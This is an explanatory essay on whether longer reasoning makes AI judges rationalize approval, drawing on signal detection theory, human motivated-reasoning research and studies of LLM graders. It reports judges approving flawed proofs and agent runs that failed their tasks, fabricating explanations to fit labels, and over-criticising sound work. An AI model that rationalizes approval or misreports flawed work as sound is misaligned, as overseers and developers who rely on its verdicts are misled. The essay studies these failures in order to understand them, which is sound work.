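# Does longer deliberation make AI evaluators rationalize approval rather than find faults?

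## AI evaluators, thinking time and the two ways to be wrong

An AI judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that evaluates a piece of work, usually another model's. The work, called the candidate, might be an exam answer, a mathematical proof, a research report, or the log of an AI agent's actions while repairing software. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Researchers also call the judge an evaluator, verifier, critic or grader.

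Many AI evaluators are now reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Users can ask for more or less of it. Longer reasoning should help an evaluator find more faults, but the evaluator might also form a favourable impression early and use the remaining time to justify it. Longer reasoning would then let more bad work through, with a more persuasive explanation.

### Where judges work

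Models produce text far faster than people can check it, so AI judges are used to check it instead. They commonly mark answers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks on which developers compare models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

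Judges also supply the rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can often compute the score for mathematics or code, but usually not for creative writing. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from 0 to 9 that a judge assigned. A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than on a benchmark, because the model learns to produce more of any kind of bad output the judge approves.

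AI evaluators also check agents. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe judges that select agent runs good enough to train on, steer agents during a task, and monitor their behaviour. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a commercial version. A developer writes a rubric describing a successful result, and a separate grader compares the agent's output with it. If the output falls short, the grader identifies what needs to change and the agent tries again, so a grader that approves too easily ends this loop too early.

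*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condensed example of such an approval, based on a real case. A hidden instruction told an assistant never to reveal the secrets in a certain file and never to mention the rule. When a user asked for one of the secrets, the assistant refused and explained that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing them. The judge had to decide only whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It answered yes, citing the assistant's refusal to reveal secrets. The assistant was right to refuse, but its explanation disclosed the hidden instruction, so the correct answer was no.

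### One candidate or two

Judges work in two formats, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* defines. In direct assessment, the judge gives one response an absolute score. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses to the same instruction. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, while direct assessment matters for tasks that need an absolute judgment, as in grading or reward models.

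A judge's leaning towards approval can show up only when it scores candidates one at a time. A judge that compares two answers must pick one, so a lenient judge and a harsh one could make exactly the same choices. Pairwise judges have other biases, such as favouring the answer presented first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) runs its analyses on pairs, so it can show whether reasoning improves a judge's choices but not whether it makes the judge more lenient. Numerical scores can reveal leniency only once someone sets a passing score, and the result then depends partly on that cut-off.

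### Traces and thinking budgets

A trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its verdict. The thinking budget is how much of that text the model may or must write. Developers measure both in tokens, which are fragments of text slightly shorter than a word on average.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, compares quick and reasoned verdicts with an unusually large gap between their token limits. For a quick verdict, the judge has ten tokens and must answer in a single word. For a reasoned verdict, it has up to 8,192 tokens (several thousand words) and works step by step before marking the candidate correct or incorrect. Some models can't be tested in the quick condition because they always reason first and run out of tokens before reaching a verdict.

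Commercial models rarely let users control thinking time so precisely. OpenAI's developer guide lists effort levels from "none" to "max", though not every model offers all of them, and says reasoning on a problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance. Claude determines whether and how much to think on each request, and the only hard limit is a cap on total output.

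Switching a judge from low to high effort only requests more thinking, and the judge may not think much longer on easy candidates, so a careful study reports the tokens it used. Models also think longer about harder problems, so comparing verdicts that follow long traces with those that follow short ones mostly compares hard candidates with easy ones. To isolate the effect of time, researchers have to change the budget and hold the candidates fixed. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens but withholds the raw text, so outsiders can measure how long its models thought but cannot read what they did with the time.

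### Two error rates and a threshold

A judge that accepts or rejects candidates can make two kinds of error. It makes a false approval when it accepts a flawed candidate and a false alarm when it rejects a sound one. The detection rate is the share of flawed candidates the judge rejects, so the false-approval rate is one minus the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound candidates it rejects.

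Peng and colleagues found both errors when they reviewed leading models' mistakes. Judges accepted partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement, and they also added requirements that were not in the rubric. Strictness could also vary within a single model. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding agents' logs and more permissive with research reports.

Papers on AI evaluators use "false positive" in opposite senses. Vaugrante and Hagendorff use it for the approval of a wrong answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, treat rejection as the positive result, so their false positive is the rejection of correct work. A reported fall in false positives can therefore mean either that an evaluator approved fewer wrong answers or that it rejected fewer correct ones.

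Overall accuracy does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5, in its high thinking mode, judged 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems, all of them flawed. It rejected 41 and accepted seven, so it was right 85% of the time, but anyone using it to find a correct proof would have ended up with seven wrong ones. Neither supplying a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgments fixed this.

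Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for decisions under uncertainty, gives a way to pull the errors apart. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, accuracy reflects both how well the evidence distinguishes two states of the world and how cautiously the decision maker responds to it. Imagine that each candidate leaves the judge with some amount of evidence of a fault. Flawed candidates leave more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge rejects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, is a standard reference for the calculations, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?*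 (2026) applies the same formulas to language models that must decide when to act:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. It converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve below which that proportion lies, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of zero means the judge rejects flawed and sound work equally often. A high c means the judge is lenient and rejects work only when there is a lot of evidence against it. If a researcher counts approval of sound work as the hit instead, d' stays the same and c changes sign.

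### A worked example

A hypothetical judge rejects 60 of 100 flawed candidates and 10 of 100 sound ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, its d' is 1.53 and its c is 0.51. The table gives some possible results of letting the judge think longer about the same candidates.

| Invented judge | Flawed rejected, of 100 | Sound rejected, of 100 | d' | c | Accuracy if 80% of candidates are sound |
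|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short thinking | 60 | 10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 84% |
| Longer, more lenient | 45 | 4 | 1.63 | 0.94 | 85.8% |
| Longer, worse at telling them apart | 45 | 10 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Longer, better search | 75 | 10 | 1.96 | 0.30 | 87% |
| Longer, more suspicious | 75 | 20 | 1.52 | 0.08 | 79% |

A judge that rejects only 45 flawed candidates approves 55, up from 40, whatever the reason. If its false alarms have dropped to 4, it still tells flawed work from sound about as well as before but needs more evidence to reject, and its user could correct that with a stricter threshold. If its false alarms have stayed at 10, it has become worse at telling them apart, and changing the threshold won't fix that. Similarly, of the judges that reject 75, the one that searches better catches the extra 15 without rejecting more sound work, while the suspicious one catches them by rejecting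 more of everything.

The criterion, c, changes even when the false-alarm rate stays at 10, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint shifts as the groups draw together or apart. It is safest to read c alongside d' and the two raw rates.

Accuracy is most misleading when flawed work is rare. If 80% of candidates are sound, the more lenient judge scores 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 45 = 85.8%, up from 84% before. In a batch of a thousand, it makes fewer mistakes overall because false alarms fall from 80 to 32. But false approvals rise from 80 to 110, and the share of approved work that is flawed rises from 10% to 12.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of flawed and sound candidates, the same change would lower accuracy from 75% to 70.5%. Whether longer thinking appears to help can therefore depend on the share of flawed candidates in the test set. Peng and colleagues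 avoid this problem by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of candidate, but that average doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or suspicious.

Real judges show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues had five models review restaurant recommendations and varied how elaborately the assistant described its own checking. When the evidence carried no labels tying it to a restaurant, accuracy fell from 80% with no description to 70% with the most elaborate one. The whole decline came from false alarms, which rose from 39% to 60%, while the judges' skill, measured by d', rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that a judge's design rarely affected its accuracy but consistently affected its leniency, which they define as the share of a judge's errors that are false approvals. Detailed prompts cut that share by 28.9 percentage points.

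These measures are imprecise in small studies. With a hundred candidates of each kind, the standard error of each d' in the table is between 0.2 and 0.3. The rise from 1.53 to 1.63 is well within sampling error, and even the fall to 1.16 would take several hundred candidates of each kind to establish with any confidence. The formulas also assume that the evidence has the same spread for flawed and sound work. If the spreads differ, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in sensitivity.

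### What longer thinking might do

If judges rationalize, meaning that they defend a verdict they already favour instead of testing it, their detection rate should fall as the thinking budget grows. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that they do rationalize. It changed the labels attached to summaries and found that judges frequently produced explanations to fit the new labels. The prediction of more false approvals holds only for judges that start out inclined to approve, such as those with what Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias, because a judge that defends its first impression should also defend an unfavourable one. In the table, rationalization could produce either of the judges that reject 45, but the error rates can't prove it. A judge that noticed a fault and then wrongly dismissed it would produce the same count of false approvals.

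The hopeful prediction is that evaluators use the extra time to search for faults, so they detect more of them without raising more false alarms, and d' goes up. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examined individual cases and found that reasoning helped judges when the task called for explicit verification, as mathematics and code often do. On factual recall and short question answering, judges with and without reasoning usually agreed, so there was little to gain.

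The same case analysis also gives reason to worry about over-criticism. Reasoning sometimes led a judge to widen the evaluation to considerations unrelated to the task. Nearly any piece of work contains something to object to, so a judge that keeps looking may reject sound candidates over trifles. False alarms would then rise and c would fall. Detection would probably rise too, so a higher detection rate is not by itself evidence of better search.

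Finally, more thinking may change nothing, because the verdict may already be fixed before the reasoning begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could tell from a model's internal activity whether it would decide to use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) likewise predicted models' final answers from internal activity that preceded the reasoning. These experiments tested models making their own choices and answering questions, and a model judging someone else's work may behave differently. Still, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that lower reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency, although their judges were given the verified answer and so had little to work out.

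When longer reasoning leaves a judge's overall agreement unchanged, its individual verdicts may still have changed. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the reference grades on which proofs passed 84% of the time, whether it used about 2,400 reasoning tokens or about 10,400, at four times the cost. But ten of the 200 verdicts flipped, and the changes cancelled out. A judge could therefore find more faults in some proofs and rationalize approval of others without changing its totals. Agreement did rise for another judge, GPT-OSS-120B, from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting.

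## Why more thinking could defend a first impression, and what experiments on people show

Thinking longer gives a judge more to go on, but how the judge weighs what it finds can determine whether the extra time leads it toward approval or toward finding faults. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a judge is examining a flawed candidate. Each step of thought turns up one sign, which points to a fault with probability 0.6 and to soundness with probability 0.4. The judge counts each sign of soundness as one point towards approval. It discounts the signs of a fault, so each of those costs only k points, and it approves if the total is above zero. On average, one step moves the judge towards approval by

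0.4 − 0.6k

points. A judge that counts faults in full (k = 1) drifts towards rejection by 0.2 points a step, and one that counts them at half value (k = 0.5) drifts towards approval by 0.1. The break-even value is k = 2/3. Since the direction stays the same however many steps there are, longer thinking amplifies the lean that is already there.

The model can also produce false alarms if sound candidates mirror flawed ones and show signs of a fault 40% of the time.

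| Weight on signs of a fault (k) | Steps of thought | Flawed candidates approved | Sound candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 62% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 91% | almost none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 37% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 6% | under 1% |

Ten times as much thinking makes the first judge far more lenient and the second far more accurate. Both still become much better at telling flawed from sound work, with d' rising from about 1.3 to about 4.1 in each case, because discounting faults has the same effect as moving the threshold. A judge rejects when signs of a fault make up more than 1/(1 + k) of the evidence it has found, which is 67% for the first judge and 53% for the second. For flawed candidates, that share is about 60% in the long run, so the first judge becomes more confident in approving them even as its trace accumulates evidence that they are flawed. Rationalization of this kind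 would change the criterion c but not d', and a stricter threshold would correct it.

A first impression might enter the model as a head start. A judge that begins two points in favour of approval but counts faults in full will lose that advantage after about ten steps, so more thinking corrects the impression. If the impression lowers the weight k below 2/3, no amount of thinking corrects it. The impression might also steer the search. If p is the chance that a step turns up a sign of a fault, the drift towards approval is (1 − p) − pk, and the break-even weight is (1 − p)/p. A judge that looks mainly for support, so that p falls to 0.45, will drift towards approval even if it counts every fault it finds in full. This is worse than discounting faults, because the faults it never looked for are missing from the trace and a stricter threshold can't recover them.

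This model simplifies real reasoning. In practice, steps build on one another, and a judge might discount faults more heavily as it grows more confident. One fatal error in a proof should also outweigh any number of correct lines. But the model distinguishes an initial leaning, whose effect fades with more thinking, from a bias in searching for or weighing evidence, whose effect grows. Psychologists have looked for both in people.

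### Wanting a conclusion and merely leaning towards one

In motivated reasoning, a person's wish for a particular conclusion affects how they reason about it. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguished the goal of reaching an accurate answer from a directional goal, which is to reach a particular answer. In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures and may construct a theory about why their personality suits academic work. They don't notice that they would have recalled different memories if they had hoped for something else.

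In terms of the model, this is mostly a bias in the search. It has a limit, because people often give in when they face strong arguments against what they want to believe. With time to think, a motivated reasoner may therefore build a case or discover that no good case exists.

Kunda's review contains some of the most direct evidence on first impressions. In a primacy effect, early information counts for more than later information because it came first. Kruglanski and Freund found smaller primacy effects when people expected to justify their judgments or knew that the judgments would affect someone's life. Tetlock found the same for judgments of guilt in a simulated murder trial. Time pressure made such biases stronger. These results suggest that people can often overcome a first impression by thinking carefully.

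More careful thought can also make judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger gave people information that was irrelevant to a prediction they had to make. The irrelevant information swayed people who expected to justify their predictions more than it swayed others, apparently because they were processing everything in a more complex way. Thinking harder with a poor method was enough to produce this effect, even without a desire for a particular answer. Similarly, reasoning sometimes leads an AI judge to consider things unrelated to the task.

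It is also unclear how much motivated reasoning requires a motive. According to Kunda, psychologists' main criticism of this research in the 1970s was that people might draw self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible, not because they wanted them to be true. Either explanation could account for almost any single experiment. Even if an AI judge has no desires, an expectation that most work is sound could therefore lead it to search for and weigh evidence as if it wanted to approve the work.

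Abraham Tesser's experiments come closest to testing how thinking affects an initial leaning that people have no stake in defending. In work that Tesser (1978) reviewed in *Self-Generated Attitude Change*, people formed an opinion of a person or an issue and then either thought about it for a while or did something distracting. Thinking without new information tended to make attitudes more extreme in the direction they already pointed, so people who liked someone, for example, came to like them more. As the drift model predicts, longer thinking produced larger shifts, at least over the few minutes that such experiments lasted.

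Tesser proposed that people's existing ideas about a subject guide what comes to mind, so new thoughts tend to agree with the initial attitude. The effect was weaker when people had the subject in front of them, since its actual features limited what they could imagine. An AI judge normally has the whole candidate in front of it and can recheck a line of a proof, whereas people in Tesser's experiments who thought about a stranger had to rely on memory. If thinking alone does make AI judges' opinions more extreme, the danger should be greatest when there are few facts to check, as in judging the quality of an essay.

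Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory gives a more general reason to expect one-sided reasoning. It holds that human reasoning serves mainly to persuade others and to evaluate their attempts at persuasion. Someone making an argument doesn't need to find its flaws, because the listener will. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased and undemanding when they produce reasons for their own views, and much more exacting when they assess someone else's. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) cites Mercier and Sperber's observation that people often fail to apply a rule of logic in abstract laboratory puzzles but readily use the same rule in an argument, as evidence that the setting matters.

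An AI judge is in the listener's position, so on this theory it should judge well. But a judge that writes a reasoning trace also produces arguments. If it has settled on a verdict by the third sentence, the rest of the trace could be advocacy for that verdict, with no opponent to answer it.

### Where people spend their extra thought

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, measured how long people considered arguments and what they thought about them. The participants were Stony Brook University students, 126 in one study and 136 in the other. Each student rated the strength of four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action, all taken from interest groups' publications. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside and be as objective as possible, and said they would have to explain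 the controversy to other students.

The students still rated arguments on their own side as stronger, unless they knew little about politics or had weak opinions. A computer secretly timed them. On average, they spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, and that difference was not quite statistically significant. The most knowledgeable students and those with the strongest opinions spent four to seven seconds longer, or 25–50% more. When students in the second study listed their thoughts, they made far more comments on arguments they disagreed with than on ones they agreed with, and nearly all their comments on the opposing arguments were hostile.

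In another task, students who had just been told to be even-handed chose which arguments to read, knowing which organisation had supplied each one. The most knowledgeable still showed the search bias from the model, picking like-minded sources 70–75% of the time. A typical well-informed opponent of gun control opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

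Attitudes also became more extreme. Taber and Lodge regressed each student's attitude after the task on the same student's attitude before it. A slope above 1 means polarization. Among the most knowledgeable third of students who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.268, so their attitudes were about 27% more extreme afterwards. Students who had judged the arguments more even-handedly showed no significant polarization. Earlier researchers had often found none when they measured attitudes directly, and Taber and Lodge suspected that the material in those studies was too bland to provoke people.

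Taber and Lodge measured reading time but did not control it, so their results don't show that the extra seconds caused the polarization. The students may have read for longer simply because they disagreed. Their scepticism may also have been partly rational. Taber and Lodge have some sympathy with the view that a carefully formed opinion deserves more trust than a lobby group's latest argument. Similarly, an AI judge with good reason to think a source reliable would be right to discount a weak sign of a fault. The discount becomes a problem when it no longer depends on how good the evidence is.

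Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) found the same uneven scrutiny when people judged news about their own health. In one experiment in *Motivated Skepticism*, people tested their saliva with a strip of paper, supposedly to find out whether they had an enzyme deficiency. The result meant good health for some and a risk of illness for others. Those with bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished, and were more likely to repeat it, than those with good news.

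These experiments complicate the idea that longer thinking leads to approval. People gave less thought to conclusions they welcomed than to ones they didn't. If a lenient AI judge behaves the same way, it will approve flawed work after a short look, and the remedy would be to make it look longer. Once it noticed a fault, though, it would begin to rationalize, putting extra effort into explaining the fault away as people did with unwelcome arguments. A larger thinking budget could therefore help the judge find faults it would otherwise miss, but make it more likely to excuse those it had already noticed.

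### Does skill at reasoning make it worse?

The best-known evidence that better reasoners rationalize more comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. One version showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream, and another showed in how many cities crime fell or rose with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Finding the correct answer required comparing two ratios, and the researchers chose the numbers so that the obvious shortcuts would give the wrong answer. They could make the same numbers support either conclusion by swapping the column headings.

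Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. Numeracy, or skill with numbers, helped a good deal when the problem was about skin cream. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered that version correctly, compared with 57% for the version about a gun ban. On the gun ban, people were more likely to find the correct answer if their politics favoured it than if their politics favoured the wrong one. This gap was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy. The estimated difference between the gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16.

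Leibo and colleagues illustrate how skilled people might argue their way out of correct results. They model human minds on large language models and treat deliberation as a long chain of thought. Their imagined participant supports gun control, notices that among cities with a ban, more had a fall in crime than a rise, and likes that answer. The participant then calculates the ratios correctly and gets the opposite result, but spends several more steps finding reasons to distrust the calculation and returns to the original answer. Leibo and colleagues argue that when a person's political identity steers the reasoning, the chain becomes more biased as it grows longer.

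Kahan and colleagues instead expected skilled people to calculate when the shortcut gave an answer they disliked, and to stop at the shortcut when they liked its answer. Their results fit that account better. Numeracy raised the success rate when the correct answer was welcome, but made little difference for liberal Democrats when it was unwelcome. The gap between the two cases grew with numeracy because skilled people caught more errors when the correct answer was welcome, not because they made more errors when it was unwelcome. The experiment recorded only people's answers, so it can't rule out that some of them calculated correctly and then talked themselves out of the result, but it contains no direct evidence that anyone did.

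Kahan and colleagues also stressed that the conditions for this effect are rare, because very few factual questions become symbols of loyalty to a group. On other questions, people who are better at reasoning about science generally use that ability to get better answers. Most of what an AI judge evaluates is like the skin cream question, in that group loyalty isn't at stake.

Attempts to reproduce the effect have gone poorly. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021), whose analysis was planned and registered in advance, did not find the effect, though the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting it. Ballarini and Sloman had earlier failed to replicate it while testing a way to reduce bias. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), with which Kahan is associated, questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's experiment was a convincing replication.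 Regardless of that dispute, the main weakness of this evidence for the present question is that numeracy is a lasting trait, and people who are good with numbers differ from others in many ways besides how long they think.

Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, varied how long people had to think. About 1,200 Swedes interpreted similar tables about refugees and crime, gender quotas and company profits, and a skin lotion. A randomly chosen half had 45 seconds per table, and the rest had as long as they liked. Both political topics produced motivated reasoning. People who called themselves "Swedes" rather than "world citizens" were 14 percentage points less likely to see that crime had fallen in places that received refugees. People who put equality ahead of free choice in the labour market were 13 points less likely to see that companies with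 quotas had done worse.

Time pressure made no difference to either effect. More numerate people showed less motivated reasoning about refugees but more about quotas. Strömbäck and colleagues also mention work by Tappin and colleagues, in which people who did better on a test of reflective thinking updated their beliefs with less bias.

The time limit was mild, though. The median answer took 32 seconds under time pressure and 56 seconds without it, and everyone could read the scenario description at leisure before the table appeared. An AI judge's high setting may allow many times as much reasoning as its low one, so finding no effect from 24 extra seconds is weak evidence about so large a difference. The result does count against the idea that people start rationalizing as soon as they have time to think.

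In *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020), Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook found that extra time helped people tell true political headlines from false ones. They asked Americans whether each headline was accurate. Participants first had to answer quickly while holding something else in memory, and could then reconsider the same headline with no time limit or memory task. After reconsidering, they believed fewer of the false headlines but no fewer of the true ones. In the terms used for AI judges, they made fewer false approvals without raising more false alarms.

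They also could easily have rationalized, since many of the headlines flattered one political party. If deliberation mainly served to defend partisan loyalties, the gap between the parties should have widened with reconsideration, but it did not. This is probably the most relevant of the human experiments, because it keeps the headlines the same, varies the conditions for thinking and separates the two kinds of error. However, false headlines are often implausible on their face, so a few seconds' thought and ordinary knowledge may be enough to reject them. A reader checking a long proof can much more easily be satisfied before finding a subtle error.

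### Auditors and their clients

Auditors do roughly what AI judges do. They examine someone else's work and decide whether it is acceptable. They are supposed to be independent, but their client wants them to approve the work.

Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003), in *The Effect of Quality Assessment and Directional Goal Commitment on Auditor's Acceptance*, studied a requirement that auditors assess the quality of a client's preferred accounting method, not just whether it is permissible. This fuller assessment could make auditors more willing to accept the method, though one might expect it to make them tougher. Kadous and colleagues explain this through commitment to a directional goal in Kunda's sense. An auditor who already hopes to support the client can use the assessment to gather reasons for doing so.

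This is the human evidence closest to the fear about AI judges, because an instruction to evaluate more thoroughly had the opposite of its intended effect. But assessing quality changes the question as well as the effort put into answering it, and an auditor who looks for merits in a method will naturally find some, so this is not a clean test of thinking time.

Other research supports the role of commitment. Kerler (2005), in *The Effects of Auditors' Trust in Client Management on Auditors' Judgments*, gave 89 professional auditors a case in which their past dealings with a client's managers had been either satisfying or unsatisfying. Those with good experiences trusted the managers more, and auditors with more trust saw a lower risk of fraud. In a separate study, Kerler found that auditors with more trust were also more committed to supporting the client's methods, and those with more commitment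 were more likely to find the methods acceptable. The client's financial importance affected neither their commitment nor their judgment of the methods.

Open pressure can have the reverse effect. *Auditors Dilemma*, from the Smith School of Business, describes a re-analysis of a 2003 experiment with American auditors. Those who perceived more pressure from the client were less willing to accept its aggressive accounting policy. An obvious attempt at influence may make people wary in a way that a pleasant relationship does not.

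How auditors interpret their own past behaviour can also affect whether they challenge a client. *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors' Willingness to Challenge Management's Preferred Accounting* (Ricci, 2022) reports an experiment in which auditors who had served a client well were less willing to challenge it if they saw that service as a sign of commitment to the client. The effect disappeared when they saw the same service as progress towards a goal, although the theory had predicted that it would reverse.

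### What changes the direction

If the same amount of thought can defend a conclusion or overturn it, something else must determine which happens. Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to be enough. Taber and Lodge's students were given that instruction and remained biased, and Kunda lists several other experiments in which urging people to be accurate failed to remove a bias.

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston compared a general instruction to be unbiased with a more specific one. They asked students with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Students told to be as objective and unbiased as possible still favoured the study that agreed with them. The bias largely disappeared among students told to ask themselves at each step whether they would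 have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

In the drift model, asking people about the opposite result acts on k directly, because it makes them compare the weight they gave a flaw with the weight they would have given it if the result had been the opposite. Asking them to be objective leaves k unchanged, because people who discount evidence usually believe they are weighing it fairly. Kunda gives a similar explanation for why accuracy goals sometimes fail. People need to have a better method, recognise that it is better, and be able to use it.

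Kunda reports that in Tetlock's experiments, expecting to have to justify a judgment reduced bias only if people knew about this requirement before they saw the evidence. Learning of it afterwards, but before giving their judgment, made no difference. Presumably they had already taken in the evidence in a biased way, so they had only a biased version of it to think about.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of research on how having to justify oneself affects thinking, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) concluded that people who must justify a decision they have already made tend to look for reasons why it was right. People were most likely to think self-critically when they learned before deciding that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. When they knew what the audience wanted, they often just shifted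 their views towards it.

An AI judge that gives a score and then explains it has already committed to a verdict when it writes the justification. If it reasons before scoring, it can still be self-critical, unless its verdict was already settled before it began to write.

People also seem to scrutinize an argument less when they know it is their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) had people solve reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. Later they showed participants answers and arguments attributed to other people, but one of these was actually the participant's own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had made a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad.

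This result is encouraging for anyone who uses a separate judge. The participants were able to see what was wrong with their reasoning, but did not do so while they thought it was their own. This agrees with Mercier and Sperber's prediction that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. It also suggests that changing whose argument it appears to be can help more than adding time, since the participants were no cleverer the second time they read it.

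A financial stake can shift beliefs even when no identity or earlier opinion is involved, but the effect may be small. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, showed people a ball that a computer had drawn from one of two urns and asked how likely it was to have come from Urn X. The same colour could point to either urn, depending on which of two equally likely arrangements was in use. In one part of the experiment, participants earned more money if the urn was X, whatever they reported. This bonus raised their reported belief in X by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

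The average hides a large difference between people. More than 60% combined the two possible explanations of the colour according to how likely each was, and the stake moved their beliefs by only half a point. About 17% relied only on the explanation that fitted best, and their beliefs moved by 8.4 points. When someone uses a single explanation, a slight preference can make them switch to another and change everything they conclude. Qiao notes that the evidence on whether people respond more to good news than to bad is mixed overall. But a judge could have the same habit without any strong motive, settling on one reading of the candidate and no longer considering the alternatives.

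### Which of these conditions an AI judge may lack

An AI judge that sees a candidate for the first time has no salary that depends on the verdict and no friends who would shun it for the wrong answer. Kahan and colleagues explain their result by this kind of social penalty, so it gives little reason to expect the same of a model marking mathematics. The auditors' results carry over only if something replaces the auditor's relationship with the client. Training might supply a substitute if the model has learned from people who rewarded agreeable answers, but that would give it a habit of approval rather than a stake in the particular case.

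Prior commitment is easier to recreate. A user can create it by showing the judge an earlier verdict, and the judge can create it by stating a view in the opening lines of its trace. Language models write each word based on the words before it, so an early "this looks correct" becomes part of what the judge reasons from. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a pattern-completing mind choosing between two answers may favour the one that already has a justification. That would give a first impression a growing advantage, even if the judge had no desire for it to be right.

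Most AI judges read another model's work, but developers sometimes use the same model to write an answer and to check it. Trouche and colleagues' participants were less critical of an argument only when they believed it was their own, and a model does not necessarily recognise its own writing. Still, a model that makes a certain mistake when it writes may find the same mistake convincing when it reads, even if it has no bias towards its own work.

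People with no stake, commitment or authorship to defend can still have an initial leaning and time to think about it. Tesser's work suggests that this alone can strengthen the leaning, while Bago and colleagues' participants used the time to correct themselves. The results may differ partly because people can check a headline against what they know, whereas liking a stranger is largely a matter of taste.

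Much of human bias consists of stopping early, as Ditto and Lopez's participants did when the saliva test gave the result they wanted. Unlike people, an AI judge that must fill a minimum thinking budget has to continue after reaching a favorable verdict. It may then find a fault it would otherwise have missed, or it may only produce more arguments for the candidate.

The extra reasoning might not affect the verdict. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of moral judgment by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla in which people had to keep another task in mind. Their judgments stayed the same, but the usual signs of rationalization disappeared. If some AI verdicts are also fixed before the reasoning starts, a longer trace would make mistaken approvals more persuasive to readers but not more frequent.

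## Experiments that change how long the judge thinks

The most direct test of extra thinking time is to have a judge evaluate the same candidates twice, once with a small thinking budget and once with a large one. If the judge finds fewer faults with the larger budget, that would suggest rationalization. If it finds more without raising more false alarms, that would suggest it is searching more effectively.

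### Judges of web and computer agents

Andrade and colleagues found what looks very much like rationalization in AI judges. The judges evaluated about 1,300 runs in which AI agents attempted tasks on simulated websites (VisualWebArena) or a simulated desktop computer (OSWorld). One agent, told to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind, searched for it, clicked the first result and put it in the basket. The agent didn't sort by price or check out, but the judge called the run a success. Another agent gave an answer that nothing in the run supported, and the judge approved that too. Andrade and colleagues say that judges produce reasoning to justify such verdicts, and that this is one reason for agreement bias.

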